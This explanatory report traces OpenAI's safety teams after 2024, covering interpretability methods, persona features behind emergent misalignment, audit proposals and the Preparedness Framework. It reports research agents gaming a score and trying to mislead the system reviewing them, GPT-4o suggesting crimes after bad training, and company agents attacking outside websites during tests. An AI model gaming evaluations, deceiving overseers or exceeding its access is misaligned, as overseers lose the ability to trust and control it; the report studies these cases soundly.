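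According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' fixes did not degrade the models' other abilities, but instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check still passed these fixes because, with only 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

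A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed.

The last experiment came closest to the 2023 plan for each generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix all ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The 65% is inflated because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced it. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index,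 a combined measure, whereas Burns and colleagues had tested supervisors millions of times smaller than their students.

Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures because public tests already existed for them. They excluded scalable oversight because people can misjudge an automated researcher's work and miss its errors. OpenAI had planned to use such a researcher on the problems that people can't grade. Anthropic hopes to do the same by having agents improve weak-to-strong supervision on tasks with clear scores, then using the improved methods to train agents to judge vaguer research. That would require a weak-to-strong method that works across subjects and on large models, and the one the company tried on Sonnet 4 did not meet that requirement.

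## OpenAI's interpretability research after the 2024 departures

The interpretability group on OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its leaders in 2024 but kept three of the four main contributors to its last paper. Those three went on publishing at OpenAI, and the agenda appeared to continue. Soon afterwards, other researchers began to doubt the group's main method, so a later change of direction could have had scientific causes.

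### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

A language model contains many neurons, small units that each put out one number, the neuron's activation, for every word or part of a word the model reads. Researchers used to look through the passages that activated a neuron and guess what it responded to, which is impossible for a model with millions of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the guessing. GPT-4 did the work, and the model under study was GPT-2, which is much older and smaller. Each neuron went through three steps:

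1. Explain. GPT-4 reads passages of text with the neuron's activation next to each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 gets only the description and a passage, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word.
3. Score. The predictions are compared with the real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the description is useless.

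OpenAI published the paper in May 2023, two months before it announced Superalignment, and already described the work as a step towards automating alignment research. The paper covered all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of them had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were "not very interesting". The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and the method did worse on larger models, the ones OpenAI wanted to understand.

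Even an explanation with a high score could be wrong. Leo Gao, a co-author of the paper, found a neuron that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that mentions only the word "stop" scores well, because the score depends mostly on passages that activate the neuron strongly, and "stop" appears in all of them. The mistake would show up in a passage about a bus stop, where the explanation predicts a strong activation but the neuron doesn't respond.

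The explanations also describe what activates a neuron but not what effect it has. OpenAI's example was a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it could keep a count of sentences.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons have no short explanation because they respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. It then has to represent each concept as a combination of neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. This can work because only a few concepts matter in any one passage.

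A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to recover the concepts from the combinations. Anthropic and others had already applied the technique to language models when Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, worked out how to train very large ones. Their version has three parts:

- The encoder takes x, the list of activations at one point in the language model, and gives a value to each of a much larger number of "latents", which are the candidate concepts. The top-k rule then keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)).
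- The decoder rebuilds the activations from the few latents that remain: x̂ = W_dec z + b.
- The reconstruction loss is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. Training adjusts the two tables of weights, W_enc and W_dec, and the offset b to make this loss small.

Earlier versions used a penalty on large latent values in the loss instead of a top-k rule. The penalty kept most latents at zero but also shrank the ones that mattered.

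In an invented example, a model has only two neurons and represents three concepts. Each concept is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of the two neurons. When the model reads a poem, the activations are x = (3.1, 3.9), b is zero, and k is 1.

| Latent | Direction | Value from the encoder | After the top-k rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | 3.1 | 0 |
| Legal text | (0, 1) | 3.9 | 0 |
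| Poetry | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98 | 4.98 |

The decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), which is very close to x, with a loss of about 0.02. Keeping the legal latent instead would have given (0, 3.9) and a loss of 9.61. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would have had trouble naming it, because it responds to both French text and poetry.

In this example, an autoencoder that could use two latents might rebuild x with zero loss as 3.1 of French text plus 3.9 of legal text, and anyone reading the latents would mistake the poem for a French contract. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the latents match the model's own concepts, which became the main worry about the method.

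### The GPT-4 autoencoder

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In large autoencoders, most latents tend to "die", meaning they stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% died in some of the group's tests. With two changes to the training, only 7% of the 16 million died. An Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents had ended up with only about 12 million live ones.

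Some of the latents were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. But many others had no clear pattern, and OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledged that the company had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right.

The group also measured how much of GPT-4 the autoencoder missed. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, its predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Gao and colleagues preferred this comparison to the measure earlier researchers had used, on which the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. The earlier measure compares the damage with that from deleting the activations altogether, which is so great that almost any reconstruction scores well. If GPT-4's prediction error were 2 normally, 12 after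 deletion and 2.18 with the autoencoder (invented numbers), the score would be (12 − 2.18) ÷ (12 − 2) = 98.2%.

OpenAI thought that covering all the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of latents. Even then, researchers would know which concepts were present at one point in the model, but not how the model had computed them or used them afterwards.

### Who left and who stayed

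The GPT-4 results appeared on 6 June 2024, about three weeks after Sutskever and Leike left. The paper thanks both for leading the team, and thanks David Farhi of OpenAI for supporting the work after they left.

The 2023 and 2024 papers have 13 authors between them. Goldman named four of them among the people who had left by August 2024, and described a fifth, William Saunders, as a former colleague of Kokotajlo's.

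| | Authors of the 2023 paper | Authors of the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Left by August 2024 | Bills, Leike, Saunders, Sutskever, Wu | Leike, Sutskever, Wu |
| Published interpretability research at OpenAI in 2025 | Gao, Mossing, Tillman | Dupré la Tour, Gao, Tillman |
| Neither | Cammarata, Goh | Goh, Radford, Troll |

Most of the losses were among senior staff. The team's two leaders left, as did Saunders and Jeffrey Wu, who had led the 2023 project. Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. But Gao, the 2024 paper's primary contributor, stayed, as did two of its three other core contributors, Tom Dupré la Tour and Henk Tillman. The people in the last row may have left later or moved to other subjects. A 2025 OpenAI paper thanks Gabriel Goh, Alec Radford and Rajan Troll for discussions, but it also thanks Wu, who had left, so this doesn't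 show who still worked there.

In April 2025 a paper appeared under the name of OpenAI's interpretability team, four months after Atkinson and Feucht (2024) had called it the "(departed but not forgotten) OpenAI Interpretability team" in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes. Dan Mossing, who had run many of the experiments for the 2023 paper, was an author of the new one and at least three more that year. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he leads OpenAI's interpretability team and prefers "simple, practical" approaches to making models safer (MATS's *Dan Mossing*).

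### Persona features

The best-known result of this period concerned emergent misalignment. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o trained on insecure code also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

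They used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model:

1. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations while it read ordinary training text.
2. They ran the normal model and the badly trained ones on 44 test prompts, and picked the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most.
3. They steered the normal model with each of these latents, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten latents that most reliably made it give malicious answers.
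4. They steered the badly trained models away from those ten latents, and the malicious answers became less common.
5. They looked at the texts that activated each latent most, partly with the 2023 method of having a language model write the explanation.

The latent with the strongest effect, which the group called the "toxic persona" latent, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Its activity sometimes indicated a problem before ordinary tests did. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment. Because the group chose the ten latents for their effect on the same 44 prompts, that effect is probably larger than it would be on other prompts. But the latents worked across several models trained on different bad advice, which chance would not explain.

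OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the latents whose activation fell most after the bad training. Several of these were connected with being a helpful assistant, and they pushed the model towards good behaviour.

The method in the June 2025 paper needs two versions of a model, one of them known to misbehave. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) describes a method that needs only one model. It takes pairs of answers that the model gave to the same prompt, one good and one bad, and estimates how much each latent contributed to each answer. The estimate is how far the latent is above its average activation, multiplied by how strongly a small increase in it would favour the answer. A latent that is 3 above its average, with a strength of 0.2, scores 0.6. A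 latent at its average scores zero, whatever its strength.

The researchers tried this on a model that gave bad health advice and on one that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first in both cases, which seems to have been unexpected. It activates on outraged political writing, and steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%.

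### Models with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models to be easier to understand, instead of using an autoencoder to find order in an existing model. A weight is the strength of a connection between two parts of a model, and an ordinary model uses nearly all of its weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models.

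They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its answers. The remaining part, which they call a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of the same ability.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for one type and negative for the other. A later part of the model finds the detected mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit still works with the rest of the model switched off, and removing it makes the model fail.

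Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake they hadn't yet seen. One model computed how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The 2023 neuron explanations could not have supported a prediction like this, because they didn't describe how the model computed anything.

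Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. To partly address this, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. Changing the sparse model's quotation-mark signal then changed the ordinary model's answer too. So far they have shown this only for small models and simple tasks.

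The new method continues the old one more than it replaces it. The paper criticises the older approach because circuits built from autoencoder latents may partly reflect the latents the researchers chose. But each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work a "promising complement" to the analysis of ordinary models and "a very ambitious bet". Mossing was an author, and his paper with Dupré la Tour on autoencoder latents came out 18 days later.

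### Doubts about the method

Sparse autoencoders had been popular at several companies, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team once named scaling them up as one of its two main goals. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported that they were giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They had tested whether the autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differ from those in the training data. A linear probe did better than the autoencoders. This is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples, and it needs very little computation. The team said that parallel work had also influenced the decision.

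Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Autoencoders had at first seemed good at finding dataset flaws and misleading patterns, but simple methods did about as well. In a post on the results, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they add that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also signed the DeepMind report, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

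OpenAI's team published its own comparison in April 2025, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that probes built on autoencoder latents beat ordinary probes in most of the monitoring tasks they studied. This result is more favorable to autoencoders than DeepMind's, though it comes from people who had spent years on the method. The paper also described a strong alternative that doesn't depend on autoencoders, in which the task is described to the model in plain language and a probe is then applied to its activations. This beat both prompting and probing alone, but it takes more computing power each time it runs.

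The tests share a limitation, which is that a probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. Nobody had labelled examples of a "toxic persona" before June 2025, and the autoencoder isolated that feature without them. Kantamneni and colleagues allowed that autoencoders might be useful for tasks they hadn't tried, and finding concepts nobody has labelled may be one.

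In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) raised a more basic objection. It tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known concepts, and they recovered only 9% of those concepts. Real activations may be easier or harder than artificial data, but the result makes it risky to trust a latent's label without the kind of steering test OpenAI's team ran.

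The falling reputation of autoencoders is another possible explanation for the changes blamed on the departures, though it can't explain the departures themselves, which came before DeepMind reassessed the method. It is a good explanation for what happened at DeepMind, which cut back this research without losing its interpretability team. OpenAI, by contrast, kept using autoencoders after the leaders left.

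OpenAI does seem to have stopped one part of its programme, the effort to map a leading model completely. In 2024 it discussed scaling its autoencoders from 16 million latents to billions or trillions. Its 2025 autoencoder had 2.1 million, and it appears to have published nothing since on a complete map. The smaller size may have been enough for the 2025 work, and the team may have lost faith in the larger plan for scientific reasons. The published work is also consistent with another explanation, that the team lost its strongest advocate for computing power when Sutskever left.

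### The same work elsewhere

Researchers who did not work on the original papers have adopted each of the methods. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, rewrote the automated procedure for explaining autoencoder latents and cut the estimated cost of explaining 1.5 million of them from about $200,000 to $1,300.

The persona results prompted the most follow-up research. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tries to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking particular latents during training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the comparison of models before and after bad training, and found that latents for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions grew stronger in every model. Latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity grew weaker, which agrees with OpenAI's follow-up. Most of the latents that changed had nothing to do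 with alignment, so a researcher still has to sort through hundreds by hand.

OpenAI continued its interpretability research after the departures. In May 2025 a group on Anthropic's fellows programme was looking for persona features in open models, but dropped the idea after learning of a similar OpenAI paper. The group still released its autoencoders for two of those models in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025).

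Anthropic has since developed a method that combines the 2023 and 2024 ideas. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers from May and June 2026, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder uses one model to turn an activation into a written description and another to turn the description back into an activation. The text replaces the latents, so researchers do not have to work out afterwards what each latent means.

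OpenAI released the sparse-weight models with their code, and outsiders have used them as well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in one of the models and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

OpenAI's own work is harder to follow in 2026. None of the nine newest items on its publications page this autumn was about interpretability, but that is a small sample from a company that releases so much. The December 2025 paper on latents wouldn't have been on that page, since the team posted it on a separate alignment research blog.

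## OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

AGI Readiness, which OpenAI dispersed in October 2024, worked on policy rather than the inner workings of models. It studied whether OpenAI and everyone else would be prepared for AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Some of its projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team that lasted about 16 months.

### What AGI Readiness studied

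Miles Brundage spent six years at OpenAI, first as a policy researcher, then as head of policy research and finally as senior adviser for AGI readiness. In that last job, he distinguished OpenAI's readiness to look after increasingly powerful systems from the world's readiness to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI. In October 2024 he judged that neither the world nor any leading company was ready, and he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would disagree.

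He used "ready for AGI" as shorthand, because he expected AI to improve gradually rather than cross a single threshold. His team was working on a scale of "levels of AI", and he hoped to publish a paper on it with OpenAI, but no such paper seems to have appeared.

The rest of the agenda came from the policy research he had led before. He listed six subjects on which he had already published, before or during his time at OpenAI, and meant to continue. They included questions such as these:

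- How can a company prove that its systems are safe without revealing designs that rivals could copy or criminals misuse?
- What would a tax on robots do, compared with a tax on computing power?
- Is it better for many companies to develop AI, which spreads power, or for a few to do so, which concentrates the people who work on safety?
- How can governments use computer chips to control AI? A paper he helped write argues that chips suit this purpose because officials can count them, sellers can withhold them and very few companies make them. None of this is true of software.

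Some of the work had become routine at OpenAI. Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming and driving the first several system cards, the reports on a model's risks that the company still publishes. The Preparedness team was mainly responsible for testing for dangerous capabilities, though some of Brundage's staff also worked on it.

### Why Brundage left

Brundage gave three reasons and declined to rank them.

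Brundage's first reason concerned time and publishing. OpenAI had become so prominent, and people inspected its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". Meyer put this more strongly, writing that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what Brundage could say, but Brundage's own account is closer to a complaint about working for a famous company than to an accusation of censorship.

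The second reason was independence. He doubted he could be impartial about colleagues he saw every day, and people often dismissed industry warnings about fast progress as hype. The third was that he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, and the world's readiness was easier to work on from outside.

Meyer guessed at another motive. OpenAI had been narrowing Brundage's job for some time, giving part of his policy research to newer executives and then his economists to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Brundage had not replied to Meyer's questions when Meyer published.

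OpenAI offered to support Brundage's next project with funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review his publications. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because even unconditional support could make him look less independent.

A colleague who had worked with him on AI agents, dangerous capabilities and the possible sentience of AI systems resigned soon afterwards, telling co-workers that there seemed to be no place inside OpenAI to continue that work. Others at OpenAI may have continued some of it, but spreading the team among other groups did not keep someone who already knew the subjects.

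### Auditing AI companies

In 2025 Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit based on his question about proving safety. It launched publicly in January 2026.

Part of the problem it addresses is that competitors don't trust each other. A company might spend more on safety if it knew that its rivals were doing the same. It can't see what they do, so it assumes that they are cutting corners and does the same. An outside auditor that could inspect all the companies, and that they all trusted, would remove that excuse for cutting corners.

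In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how such audits might work. They define the practice as rigorous outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, along with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". At least three of the other 47 authors, Steven Adler, Cullen O'Keefe and Girish Sastry, had also worked at OpenAI, but none of the three joined AVERI's staff. Several people therefore continued the agenda after leaving OpenAI, but only Brundage built an institution around it.

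Raji and colleagues at Google argued in 2020 that only employees could interview engineers and inspect unfinished systems. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to have much of that access, including staff interviews, the internals of models and records of how a company divides its computing power. An auditor with the computing records might have settled whether OpenAI kept its promise to give Superalignment 20% of its computing power.

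They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can prove:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all developers of leading models.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and covers risks across the whole company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
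- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

The emphasis on whole companies is deliberate, and Brundage defended it again in an April interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage's *Scaling Laws* (2026). A model can do harm before its release, so an audit of released products would miss part of the danger. In 2026, for example, several companies' AI agents attacked outside websites during tests of the agents' hacking skills.

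AVERI is a think tank that also builds tools and plans pilot audits with companies, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*. It doesn't plan to become an audit firm. One of its tools, BenchRisk, rates the quality of the tests used on AI systems. An auditor could use it to vouch for a company's private tests without publishing them. AVERI staff also helped write a first standard for outside evaluators, which Brundage called an early "bronze standard". At its launch, AVERI had a proposal and some tools but had not completed an audit of a leading company.

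Brundage's institute had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted and planned a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. No single donor provides most of the money. Some of it comes from non-executive employees of leading AI companies, and five companies, including OpenAI, have offered free use of their models. This support creates a milder form of the conflict of interest Brundage worried about in 2024.

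Lawmakers have since taken up the idea. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law on standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Nearly 30 countries have backed a statement calling for independent evaluations. AVERI deserves little of the credit, because people have been calling for tests of AI systems for most of a decade and the year's incidents were a stronger argument for them than any paper. OpenAI now supports a federal bill that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies.

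The proposal's weakest point is payment. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the new laws, has pointed out, and may lose clients they displease. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between evaluators and the companies they examine. They say that other ways of paying evaluators need urgent study.

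Miranda Bogen, who worked on fairness at Meta, has a different objection. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said in September, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Auditors can report that a model is unsafe, but someone else needs the power to stop its release. A paper she co-wrote that month also warned that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and may neglect civil rights. Brundage and colleagues' four kinds of risk also include users' addiction to AI and ordinary errors that harm people, but discrimination isn't a separate category.

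### OpenAI's economists

The economists stayed together under Chatterji, the clearest case of AGI Readiness work continuing inside the company. ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026) reports that Chatterji described three areas of research at a conference in June 2026: jobs and growth, the adoption of AI by businesses, and the economics of a world after AGI. The third would have fit the old team's agenda. It includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and Chatterji admitted that traditional economics handles this badly.

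The best-known product of this work is GDPval, a test based on tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or valuing a company. A human or automatic grader compares a model's work with a professional's. Chatterji said the newest models matched or beat the professionals in about 80% of cases. He cautioned that these were selected office tasks, not whole occupations, so the figure doesn't mean AI can do 80% of anyone's job.

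In an April 2026 study, OpenAI's economists tried to connect tasks with jobs. Economists often measure a job's exposure, meaning how much of it AI could do, but Chatterji called exposure alone "too blunt a measure" in an introduction quoted by Morningstar. The study combined three factors, including how much demand rises when a product gets cheaper, which National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* illustrates with programmers.

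In a hypothetical example, AI doubles what each programmer produces and software becomes cheaper. If customers then buy three times as much software, companies need 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times as many programmers. If customers buy only 20% more, companies need 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 times as many. Programmers' exposure to AI is the same in both cases. After accounting for such differences, the study estimated that 18% of jobs were at high risk in the near term.

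People disagree about whether OpenAI publishes everything its economists find. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says AI Will Help Handle Household Chores* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that critics had accused OpenAI's economists of selective research that favoured the company's technology. WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies one of them as Tom Cunningham.

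Cunningham, who had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, went to METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. His work there includes modelling recursive self-improvement (METR's *Tom Cunningham*). That topic is therefore on the research agenda both at OpenAI and at an organisation that can publish without OpenAI's permission.

The April study came out after these complaints and included a number that was uncomfortable for OpenAI, so the company evidently doesn't suppress all bad news. But outsiders can't count the papers it never released, and the two resignations make its published economic research a less reliable record of what the team found.

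In October 2026 OpenAI's economists released *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), with figures on 165 kinds of work for which people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT. Outsiders can use the figures to compare countries, follow changes over time and match them with other statistics. But the data cover consumers, and Chatterji thinks that adoption by businesses matters more for productivity. The team also brings in university economists part-time to pursue their own projects, which gives it some researchers whose careers don't depend on OpenAI.

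### Mission Alignment

Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was leaving. Joshua Achiam, who had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and worked on safety research, led the team of six or seven people. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026.

Descriptions of the Mission Alignment team's purpose differ widely. OpenAI called it a support function that explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Data Phoenix adds that it was supposed to make sure internal operations were consistent with the mission, which would make it something like an internal watchdog. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, writes that OpenAI formed it to keep its models safe and "aligned with human values". The team's name probably influenced that last description,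 since "alignment" in AI research usually refers to models, but this team was concerned with aligning the company.

Of the two teams, only AGI Readiness had a full research agenda. Its questions went back years, it had published on most of them, and former members could continue recognisably the same work elsewhere. Mission Alignment seems to have published no research under its own name, and nobody has described a method or set of questions specific to it. It may have done research on the projects Brundage handed over, but neither he nor OpenAI has publicly identified them, so they can't be traced further.

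OpenAI called the team's end a routine reorganisation and said its members had moved to roles with similar work. It didn't name the roles, and nobody outside the company can check the claim. The claim is easier to believe for a support team than it would be for a research group, because explaining a company's mission doesn't require special data or a long-term plan.

Achiam became chief futurist, a role in which he would study how the world will change in response to AI. He was to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at OpenAI. Achiam described the work as "seeing around corners to figure out what can go wrong", which is close to what Brundage had called the world's readiness. So OpenAI briefly resumed this part of the old agenda, though Achiam had no known team. According to 莊, in *OpenAI再失一名元老*, Achiam also worked on government regulation with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. 吕 (2026),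 in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, claims that Achiam lost the power to review products before launch when he changed roles, but gives no source, and other accounts of Mission Alignment do not mention this power.

He held the post for less than six months. In July 2026 he announced that he would leave on the 24th. He said he had no particular reason, except that he had been thinking about it for a long time and that people could also work for safe AGI outside a leading laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that he was one of several senior people in safety and ethics to leave that summer. OpenAI named no successor at the time. On 20 August it began publishing essays on "the intelligence age and the next economy" (OpenAI's *Intelligence Age*), and had added only one more by early October.

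## OpenAI's Preparedness team and the disputed reorganisation of 2026

Achiam left in July 2026, the same month OpenAI reorganised most of its remaining safety staff. The changes affected Preparedness, which tested new models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the team still exists. Because OpenAI publishes test results with its major models, outsiders can follow this team's work better than Mission Alignment's.

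### What the team tested for

Preparedness worked under the Preparedness Framework, which commits OpenAI to particular steps when a model becomes dangerously capable. In the first version, OpenAI scored each model for several kinds of risk, with and without safeguards. It could release only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower.

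The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each of three subjects. All concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Subject | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training real help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
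| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected systems, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does AI research at a superhuman level, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

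When a model crosses a High threshold, OpenAI has to strengthen the security around it. For biology and cybersecurity, the company also has to protect the model against misuse before releasing it. When a model crosses a Critical threshold, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

The decision works as follows:

1. Staff describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own safety leaders, approves the description.
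2. They run automated tests, which are quick enough to repeat for frequent releases, and slower studies with experts to check that the automated tests measure the right things.
3. They write one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on whether the safeguards work.
4. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

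The team therefore supplied evidence for decisions that other people made. OpenAI could disband the team and keep the procedure, as long as someone competent still ran the tests.

The agenda had already narrowed in 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion, one of the original subjects, from the framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also split up the "model autonomy" category and kept thresholds only for self-improvement. The ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction became a research category, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents did something close to this when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

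Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework but noticed that it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models trained to be better in risky fields, such as bioengineering. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

### Who ran it

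Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) dates the team's founding to October 2023, while the AI industry newsletter Obsolete gives December. Several people led the team in succession. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, from Preparedness to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led Responsible AI at Meta, replaced him and left the job the following spring to become what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team.

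An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over all the governance. The Financial Times described a very similar arrangement in 2026 as the end of the team. But OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of Preparedness in February 2026, so it had either rebuilt the team since April 2025 or never entirely broken it up.

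### July and August 2026

In July, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, who had headed safety systems for two years, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

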